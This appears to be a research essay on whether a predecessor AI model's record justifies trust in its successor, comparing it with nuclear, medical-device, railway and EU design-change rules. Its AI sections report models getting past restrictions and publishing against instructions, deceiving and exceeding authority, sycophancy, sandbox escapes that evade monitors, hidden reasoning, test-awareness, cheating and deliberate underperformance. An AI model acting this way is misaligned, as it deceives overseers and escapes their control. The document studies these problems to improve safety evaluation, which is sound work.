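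Knowing in advance which tasks to check would help. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in updates to four families of open-weight models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested how confident each model was in its answer and how much the old and new models' predictions differed. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen question that hadn't flipped. A useless sign scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

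The new model's confidence worked well on one multiple-choice test, scoring 0.82–0.85, but only among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. A customer often doesn't know which questions those are, and without that information the score fell to 0.59–0.63. Comparisons between the two models' predictions were more useful for programming and harder mathematics, although the best sign depended on the update, and combining several signs seldom helped.

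Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. This raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points in one update, the only clear gain among their three main examples. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but failed on some questions that the new model got right. Switching back completely after a successful upgrade can likewise break more than the upgrade did, because every positive flip becomes a negative flip. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found this when models judged how well documents matched a search.

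Developers can try to prevent negative flips during training. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on that kept the new model compatible with the old one. The add-on reduced the flips in multiple-choice tasks while keeping most of the new model's improvement, and it worked best when the two models were close in ability.

The record supports about 85 to 95 percent confidence that the new model isn't much worse at one chosen task of the kind Xu and Wu tested. That confidence falls quickly for a customer who relies on many tasks. If each of 20 tasks has an independent 5 percent chance of getting worse, the chance that none will is only 36 percent. A claim that the new model is no worse at anything is almost certainly false.

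### Reliability has lagged behind accuracy

It also matters whether an unsupervised agent does the same thing each time and recognizes when it is likely to fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to measure both. They first released the study in February 2026 and later expanded it. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

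They tested the models on 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 were dropped because other researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20 percent of the time. They calculated twelve measures, grouped as follows.

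- **Consistency** is whether repeated attempts give similar results, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- **Robustness** is how much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data changes format or someone rewords the request.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety** is how often an agent breaks a rule of the task and how serious the violations are.

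Agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose two agents are both 80 percent accurate. The first solves the same 80 of 100 tasks every time and never solves the rest, while the second has an 80 percent chance of solving each task. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, and average the scores across tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. The second agent would have only a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of solving the same task five times in a row.

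Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Models often failed tasks they had shown they could do, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

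Recent models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rates better. But on the research tasks, newer models were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. The study therefore gives some support to the claim that newer agents are no less reliable on average, but someone who relies on one particular kind of reliability would have to check it separately.

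The study used only two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do, and ran each model with only one set of supporting software per test. It also mixes large and small models from three companies, so its trend over time does not directly compare each model with its replacement. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still have a good average.

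### A more persistent model at OpenAI

The clearest example of a model behaving differently from its predecessors is one that OpenAI trained to work on difficult problems for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that when the company let some of its staff use the model, it showed unwanted behavior, some of which existing evaluations had not captured.

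Earlier models tended to stop at a restriction and return to the user. This one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish them. It followed the benchmark's instructions, got past the restrictions meant to prevent publication, and posted its results. OpenAI removed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it.

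The earlier models' record was accurate but easy to misread. A model may stop at a restriction because it respects it, or because it gives up easily and lacks the skill to get past it. Only the first reason would carry over to a more persistent and capable model. Suppose an old model tries to get around a restriction in one encounter out of 100 and succeeds in one attempt out of ten, so it gets past once in 1,000 encounters. If its successor tries in half of its encounters and succeeds in half of its attempts, it gets past once in four encounters, a rate that thousands of hours of experience with the old model would not have revealed.

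The evaluations also resembled the old model's work more than the new model's. Tests designed for short tasks gave the model little time to run into restrictions, try again or forget its instructions. Many safeguards judged one action at a time, while the problems arose over long sequences of actions that could each look acceptable. The model's own improvement caused this distribution shift, because people gave it longer tasks once it could do them.

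OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI reran a small number of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

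This is evidence that the repair worked for one model in one setting. The day after OpenAI published the account, it disclosed that its agents had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity test, not in the internal use these safeguards covered.

### The GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra

A model's behavior can also change in a much smaller update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI began to reverse the update within days.

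OpenAI later said that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial of the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favorable results. It had made several changes that each seemed beneficial, including greater use of people's ratings of answers, and suspected that together they had caused the sycophancy. The model kept its name and most of its training was unchanged, so a customer relying on either would have had little reason to expect different behavior.

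OpenAI caught the change in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. The model was due in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

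OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6.1 Astra is strong evidence against assuming that conduct improves with capability. The two models had nearly the same name and came from the same company a few weeks apart. OpenAI had also become more careful by then. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted one on August 28 once that run met new safety and security requirements.

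The case also supports testing. OpenAI compared the two models on the same evaluations, saw that the new one was worse, and acted on the result. Testing missed the problem with the GPT-4o update because OpenAI had no test for the trait that changed, and it missed the problem with the long-running model because the tests didn't resemble the model's work. Testing worked in the one case where it measured the relevant behavior, while a predecessor's good conduct was poor evidence in all three.

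### Whether the same tests still work on newer models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has tested many leading models before their release and can compare successive generations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, concerns monitorability, or how well a monitor can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. The monitor is usually another AI model that reviews the system's actions, written reasoning or both.

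Earlier findings had been more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer written reasoning was usually easier to monitor. That helps only if a model needs to write its reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

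AISI also asked models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

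The 45 percent figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The 45 percent figure compares with 32 percent for the newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by a code name, so models don't simply get harder to monitor with each release.

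These experiments show that the same test can become less informative when a developer uses it on a newer model. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of an old model's violations and 60 percent of a new one's, and raises 18 alarms for each. The two models appear equally well behaved, but the old one committed about 20 violations and the new one about 30. The experiments don't show that newer models behave worse, because they measured what models can do when told to, and AISI gives no figures for how often models would hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

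A similar problem arises when a model suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 percent of runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A developer can't assume that such a model will behave the same way when it thinks nobody is checking, or that its predecessor was equally suspicious.

AISI had expected some of this. Its May 2026 report, summarized in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Capability forecasters had also predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the speed.

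AISI's tests also show how much behavior can differ between models from the same period. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show which model was more likely to misbehave.

### What has carried over

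Some traits persist across a developer's models. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude models' stated confidence matched their results particularly well on both sets of tasks. Gemini and many Claude models also took many more actions on harder research tasks, which made their costs less predictable. Someone who knew the earlier models could have made a reasonable guess about the later ones. These traits appear in nearly every task, so they are much easier to confirm than a rare serious lie.

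A situation that provokes bad conduct in one model can also provoke it in another, even at a different organization. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks. AISI had a similar case when it accidentally set up a cybersecurity test that nobody could solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

Safety methods have also worked on later models. OpenAI reports that new training made GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. It used both its own tests and outside testers to check this. In the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones, including the rules against making unauthorized changes and for verifying a customer's identity. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding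 the wrong amount, which may be due more to arithmetic mistakes than to bad intentions.

OpenAI found that when its long-running model improved on evaluations derived from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. This is some evidence that the evaluations measured something broader than those incidents. The evaluations will probably be useful for the next long-running model too, although OpenAI will have to keep adding to them.

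GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in resisting misuse, but the model meant to follow it got worse at staying within its authority. Some kinds of conduct can improve from one release to the next while others get worse. A developer therefore needs a separate claim that each kind of conduct that matters has not got worse, and the overall claim holds only if all of these do. If a developer were 90 percent confident in each of five such claims, and the claims were independent, it should be only 59 percent confident that all five were true.

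Nobody can calculate how much confidence is justified from the published cases, because companies tend to announce improvements and journalists tend to report failures. Before any tests of the new model, it is hard to justify much more than 50 percent confidence that it behaves no worse than its predecessor in any important respect. Good results on the same tests as its predecessor could raise that to perhaps 80 or 90 percent for the conduct those tests cover, provided that the monitor is about as likely to catch the new model as the old one. No developer has published a record that would justify 99 percent, the level at which an old system's reliability starts to save a lot of testing. For conduct that nobody has tested, the predecessor's clean record is weak evidence until someone works out whether the old model was unwilling to misbehave or merely unable to.

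## Rules for deciding when a changed design needs new evidence

Every industry that reuses designs has to decide how much of a design's operating record still counts after the design changes. The strictest rule is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. A manufacturer can argue under this standard that a system is proven in use, meaning it has run for a long time without serious failure. But the evidence must come from an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako and colleagues.

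This rule, read literally, would leave AI developers with almost no usable record. A model's record would end with any new post-training. It would also end when the model got a new tool or a new kind of customer, even if its weights stayed the same.

Salako and colleagues think a critic could reasonably call the rule draconian. After a change, the old record no longer comes from the process the assessor wants to predict, so the 3/T rule can't be applied to it directly. But small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability, so the record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much less relevant it has become. Discarding evidence does the most harm when a system has to be extremely reliable, because there is never enough evidence in those cases.

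Suppose a manufacturer designed an industrial controller for ordinary factory work. The manufacturer has little paperwork to prove that the controller is dependable, but it has run very well in many factories. A customer now wants to use it somewhere that difficult inputs are rarer. Salako and colleagues would expect it to do at least as well there, with a small chance that it does worse, possibly much worse. IEC 61508 would exclude the factory record, while a no-worse claim would use the record and include a probability that the controller does worse in the new setting.

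The strict rule has one practical advantage, which is that an inspector can check whether two systems are identical. If minor changes were exempt, a manufacturer would have a reason to describe every change as minor.

### Equivalence tests for medical devices and railways

American law lets manufacturers sell many medical devices without new clinical trials if the devices are "substantially equivalent" to ones already legally on the market. A new device must have the same intended use as the old one. It can use different technology if the change raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as the old one.

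A device cleared in this way can be the basis for clearing another, so small differences can add up. If each of ten successive devices were 5 percent more likely to fail than the one before, the last would be 63 percent more likely to fail than the original. Few tests would detect any one of these increases. DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rub together, reached the American market in 2005 as substantially equivalent to earlier hips. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

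French railways use a test called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. This lets engineers trade one risk against another. A driverless metro line could add a small risk of trapping passengers in the doors if it removed a larger risk of drivers passing red signals. The trade is reasonable because engineers can estimate the deaths and injuries expected from each risk. Developers would find it much harder to decide whether a new AI model is at least as safe overall as its predecessor if it resists jailbreaks better but exceeds its authority more often.

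### How an American plant can change its design

The American nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, starts from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the accidents that the plant must withstand, the equipment that deals with them and the calculations showing that it can. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a change as any addition to, removal from or modification of the plant or its procedures that affects a design function, the way of performing or controlling it, or the analysis showing that it will work. Installing a different type of pump usually counts as a change, but repainting a corridor does not.

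The owner can make a change without asking the NRC first if it leaves the operating limits in the licence alone and the answer to all eight of these questions is no. Would the change

1. make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
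4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make possible a type of accident that the analysis does not cover?
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the analysis does not cover?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material?
8. depart from the methods of calculation used in the analysis?

The rule for storing spent fuel, which FindLaw reproduces, uses much the same list. According to the NRC, the commissioners decided in 1998 to allow minimal increases in risk without approval. Before that, even a tiny increase could require it. The industry's guide to the revised rule gives some rough numbers. For example, a change that makes an accident 10 percent more frequent can still be made without approval, but one that makes a component more than twice as likely to fail can't.

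Suppose an owner wants to replace the analog controllers on two backup feedwater pumps with digital ones. Each analog controller fails once in 500 demands, and each digital one once in 1,000. Both digital controllers run the same software.

The answer to questions 1 and 5 is no, because these pumps respond to accidents and don't cause them, provided that the controllers can't start them by mistake. The answer to question 3 is no as long as the pumps deliver the same amount of water. The answer to questions 7 and 8 is also no, because the design limits and methods of calculation stay the same.

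Question 2 is harder because each new controller is half as likely to fail, but a software fault could stop both pumps at once. If the analog controllers fail independently, both fail together once in 250,000 demands. If a tenth of the digital controllers' failures come from the shared software, both fail about once in 10,000 demands, or 25 times as often. NRC staff have considered a change more than minimal if it would invalidate requirements for redundancy or diversity, so the answer to question 2 is yes. The answers to questions 4 and 6 are also yes if the safety analysis assumes that one pump will always work.

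The owner would therefore need the NRC's approval, even though each new controller is better than the one it replaces. If it bought the second controller from another supplier, with different software, it might not need approval. An AI developer has a similar problem if it rebuilds both a model and its monitor on the same new base model.

The owner decides for itself whether a change passes, but it must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. This works because the owner can compare the change with a detailed list of possible accidents and the equipment that prevents them. AI developers have no list nearly as complete. For example, before OpenAI let staff use its long-running model, it would have struggled to answer a question about new types of accident.

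### Departures from a certified design

An owner building a certified standard design has less freedom to change it. The NRC approves the design by regulation, which settles many safety questions before anyone applies to build at a particular site. The NRC's *Early site permits, standard design certifications, and combined licenses* gives the aim as safer and more reliable plants through standardization.

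The certification of the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor, divides the design information into tiers. Tier 1 covers the most important features, and an owner needs an exemption to depart from it. Tier 2 contains supporting detail. According to the text on Chan Robles, owners must also follow Tier 2 but can depart from it through a set process, which for most details resembles 10 CFR 50.59. Each plant keeps its own copy of the design document that includes its departures.

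Before granting an exemption from Tier 1, the NRC has to consider whether the reasons for it outweigh any loss of safety from making the plants less alike. An owner could therefore have to justify making a plant different from the others even if the change is harmless in itself.

By May 2026 the regulations also included Part 53, a new route to a licence. eCFR's *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval* describes a process that covers changes to a plant's programs and organization as well as its equipment. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, one criterion for making a change without approval is that the change reduces defense in depth, the use of several layers of protection, no more than minimally. The eight older questions may not suit new plants whose safety analyses depend more on estimated accident probabilities. The NRC has endorsed an alternative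 method, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

### Reactors with little operating history

A new kind of reactor has no operating record, so the NRC requires other evidence. The applicant must show, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination, that each safety feature will work and that the features won't interfere with one another. The applicant also needs enough data to check its computer models. For example, the AP1000 and its smaller predecessor, the AP600, use gravity and natural circulation to cool the core after an accident. Researchers at Oregon State University tested this cooling method on a quarter-height model with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

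A company can instead build and test a prototype plant. The NRC may then require extra safety features or restrict the prototype's location and operation during testing. Some evidence can also come from the first commercial plants. In the AP1000's test program, some tests are done only on the first plant and others only on the first three. Later plants can skip these tests because they share the design, whereas an AI developer's next model has a different design.

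Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, point out that there is little operating experience with small modular reactors, which companies hope to build in factories and install in groups. They cite IAEA figures of 62 designs in development, five under construction and four in operation. Some designs are also changing a lot. Oklo, an American company, has raised the planned output of its reactor from 1.5 to 15 megawatts and may raise it to 50. This resembles the extrapolation of the 1960s, though with much smaller reactors.

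### Faster licensing in the United States

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor "of any type". The Department of Energy also started a pilot program under which companies can build reactors outside the national laboratories without an NRC licence. The department says the designs it approves will later get a faster NRC review. In October 2025 the two agencies agreed that those reviews would focus on new risks, such as those from design changes.

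The government argues that slow licensing does harm too. According to the president's order, 133 reactors authorized in the United States between 1954 and 1978 were later completed, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The government also wants more electricity for AI data centers and military sites. If one agency has already tested a design thoroughly, a second agency may learn little by repeating the work.

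Guerra and Khlaaf consider the deadlines arbitrary because the deadlines apply whether or not a design has a safety record. They also argue that the White House has weakened the NRC's independence and given more influence to departments that want to move quickly. Some of the start-ups involved have never operated a reactor. In January 2022, the NRC rejected Oklo's first application because the company hadn't supplied enough information. Oklo has since changed its design substantially and joined the pilot program, so it may not need an NRC licence.

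The NRC can still refuse an application with too little evidence, so a deadline doesn't by itself lower the standard of proof. But the same maximum review time applies to another AP1000 and to a reactor with a completely new cooling system, which should take much longer to review. Using the Energy Department's test results makes sense if the commercial reactor closely matches the one tested. Even then, a year of successful operation in a pilot reactor provides almost no evidence about accidents that should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

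### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), includes a test that lets a developer treat an AI model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer compares the models separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of control, so a model can qualify for one risk and not for another.

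The reference model must meet three conditions.

1. It has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.
2. The developer knows enough about it, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

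The exception for older models is generous. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could be a reference model without having gone through the full assessment, as long as nobody had good reason to think it unsafe.

The new model must meet three further conditions.

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
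3. There are no known differences in matters such as architecture, capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could reasonably be foreseen to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement errors.

If the model qualifies, the developer can release it without testing by independent evaluators and need not give them free access afterwards. The developer also need not publish a summary of its report, and it can skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk identified. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code, the developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify its conclusion to the AI Office. Skipping outside evaluation saves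 effort if the developer's judgment is correct, but it excludes some of the people most likely to notice if that judgment is wrong.

The new model keeps its status only as long as the reference model does. If the reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped for the new model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replaced each of the eight leading models compared earlier in less than six months.

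The benchmark condition excludes most new flagship models because they usually score higher than their predecessors, so it better suits cheaper or less capable models. Anthropic's argument from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 has much the same structure, and the company's less favorable rating for Fable 5.1 shows why the margin matters. If a reference model's rating were revised in a similar way, the model might still serve as a reference, since a low risk can be acceptable, but the comparison would be less reassuring.

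There has been little time to see how the test works in practice. The obligations began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that companies and the AI Office were still discussing how to implement specific measures in July 2026.

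### What triggers a new assessment

A model can also change after release. If a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, the Code requires it to carry out a new assessment and update its report. OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its framework, but gives narrower examples.

| Trigger | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
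|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | Capabilities, propensities or affordances (such as access to tools) change materially | Capabilities change materially |
| Change in use | Use or integration into other systems changes materially | Use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk |
| Incident | Serious incident or near miss, including one with a similar model | Serious incident |
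| Better evidence | New tests or findings suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate | Not among the examples |
| Passage of time | Update every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Decide every six months whether to update, with exceptions |

OpenAI's list gives only examples, so the company could respond to other changes too. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or thinks a model's risks have changed. But the Code lets a developer skip the six-monthly update only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, while OpenAI's exception mentions only capabilities. A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable would therefore meet OpenAI's exception but not the Code's.

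Both also let a developer skip the six-monthly update if it will release a more capable model within a month. This avoids paperwork on a model that is about to be surpassed, although customers may keep using it for another year.

If a developer deliberately changes a model, the Code requires any resulting reassessment to be finished before the change reaches the market. This is close to the nuclear approach, but the developer has to decide what counts as "material" without anything like the nuclear industry's rough numbers.

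Other developers have tied reassessment more closely to capability, as Google does with its alert thresholds. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective computation of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in post-training and similar methods. Anyone with the figures could check these triggers, but at Anthropic's recent pace, six months would cover about three versions of Opus.

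*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, and vague commitments made it hard to predict what the companies would do. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, but words like "materially" are still too vague.

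### New post-training and a new base model

New post-training can produce a much more capable model even when the base stays the same. OpenAI's o1 apparently had the same base as GPT-4o but scored much higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, so it would have failed the EU test's benchmark condition.

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic is more troubling. The Code didn't exist yet, but the update might have met all three conditions of its test, because OpenAI had no release test that would have revealed the difference in behavior. A cautious developer could have treated the expert testers' unease as reasonable grounds for doubt.

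A model with a new base can still pass the test, even though all its weights have been replaced. GPT-4.5 had a newer base than o1 but scored lower on the same index, so it could have met the benchmark condition with o1 as the reference, at least for general ability. OpenAI would have known that the base was new, but this would have counted against the model only if the company could reasonably foresee a material increase in risk.

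A reactor owner has to ask whether a change makes a new kind of malfunction possible, and should send the change to the regulator if the owner can't rule that out. The EU test is weaker because AI developers have to consider known differences and foreseeable risks, and they often can't foresee how a new base will affect a model's conduct. Not knowing can therefore work in a developer's favor. The required safety margin should correct for this, but the Code gives no method for calculating one.

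### Whether similar scores show similar conduct

For some risks, similar benchmark scores are useful evidence. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has the intention, so the danger depends mainly on how much the model can help and how well its safeguards prevent it from helping. If the new model has no more knowledge than the reference model and its safeguards are equally good, the risk is probably similar.

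Loss of control depends much more on the model's own tendencies. The Code lists several of these tendencies as sources of risk, including colluding with other models, resisting changes to its goals and disregarding legal duties. A test of biology or programming would reveal little about any of them. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which would make it look more like a safe reference model. The Code requires developers to minimize this possibility, but they may not be able to rule it out.

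Even a test of conduct can miss an important difference if it has too few tasks. Suppose the reference model tries to get around a restriction once in 10,000 tasks and the new model does so once in 1,000. On a test of 500 tasks, the reference model has a 95 percent chance of a perfect score, and the new model has a 61 percent chance. Both would get perfect scores 58 percent of the time, and the test would then show no difference between them.

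For loss of control, the EU test therefore depends mostly on its third condition, which covers known differences in propensities. The developer could make that condition a real check by running the same conduct tests on both models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, with enough tasks to detect a meaningful difference. But the Code's general evaluation rule calls for tests of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which leaves developers some room to concentrate on capabilities, and those that do might have no known difference in conduct to report.

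## Whether fast release and correction can replace long experience

Rules for changed designs are meant to let old evidence count for a new system. An AI developer can also rely less on old evidence and collect new evidence quickly. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for its version of this approach, in which it releases a system in stages, watches how it behaves and corrects it before widening access.

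### OpenAI's case for learning from release

OpenAI at first held back its early model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected a sudden jump from AI that solves toy problems to AI that changes the world, in which case developers could learn little from weak systems except how to be careful. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), says the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, but credits that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he considers one of its most important discoveries.

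There is a strong case that fast release and correction can replace long experience for ordinary faults. Suppose a fault causes a serious failure once in 10 million requests. A test of 10,000 requests would almost certainly miss it, but a model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about ten times on the first day. The developer could then correct every copy it runs or go back to the previous model, whereas a reactor owner can rarely go back to an earlier reactor.

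Corrections in nuclear power can take decades. Researchers found around 1980 that hydrogen makes fuel cladding more brittle, but American rules still had the old limits in July 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, began to reverse its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Its research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A stopped model has no equivalent of decay heat, although programs it has already started on other computers may keep running.

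Fast replacement also gives developers more chances to learn from a complete cycle of design, use and correction. Release can reveal things nobody thought to test. After its long-running model got around restrictions during limited internal use, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. Altman adds that society needs time to understand and adapt to each new level of ability. He expects periods when AI developers and governments will have to solve serious problems together before going further, and he does not present iterative deployment as OpenAI's only safety strategy.

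### When fast correction works

Fast correction works when people can see the failures, each failure does limited harm, its effects can be undone, and the correction carries over to the next model.

If the developer needs three days to notice and fix the fault that causes ten serious failures a day, there will be about 30 failures. At $10,000 each, they would cost $300,000, which a large company can easily afford. But if one in 1,000 of these failures turns into a disaster, the chance of a disaster before the fix is about 3 percent, and over ten such faults it is about 26 percent. Fixing each fault in one day instead of three would reduce this to about 10 percent, but faster fixes can't prevent a disaster that happens the first time a fault causes a failure.

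The three days also depend on someone noticing the problem. 杨 reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI took about a week to discover the Hugging Face break-in. The company already had suitable monitoring tools but had not used them on that test because it had underestimated the system.

Some effects are irreversible even when the developer reacts quickly. By the time OpenAI removed the long-running model's unauthorized post, other people had seen the training method it described, and they later used it. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did no great harm, but a stolen password or instructions for making a weapon could spread the same way.

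The last condition is that corrections carry over to later models, since the developer will soon retire the current one. OpenAI's new training against jailbreaks seems to have helped GPT-6 Astra, but the model meant to follow it was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later systems and training methods.

### Achiam and Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

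Iterative deployment is one answer to the lack of long experience. Another is to adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions, as Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued. In 2021 he wrote that this would be enough, and that people worried about human extinction from AI were making one of the "dumbest mistakes" by rejecting those practices wholesale. A year later he called for a detailed specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of how AI should behave in different applications and how much error is acceptable in each.

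Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He worked as a physicist from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering, but he saw how his colleagues did it.

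In his account, the engineers begin by working out exactly what the device must do and the conditions it must survive. They build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including how often the parts will fail. From these models they usually learn that they need backups, safety margins and regular inspections. They then compare the models with simulations and laboratory tests. A good test produces many measurements, because a device can pass for reasons its designers don't understand, and a small disagreement with the model may reveal something they have overlooked. Even then, nobody counts on the device until it has passed realistic full-scale tests, if such tests are possible. The work also needs careful assembly and an organization that studies its faults and near misses.

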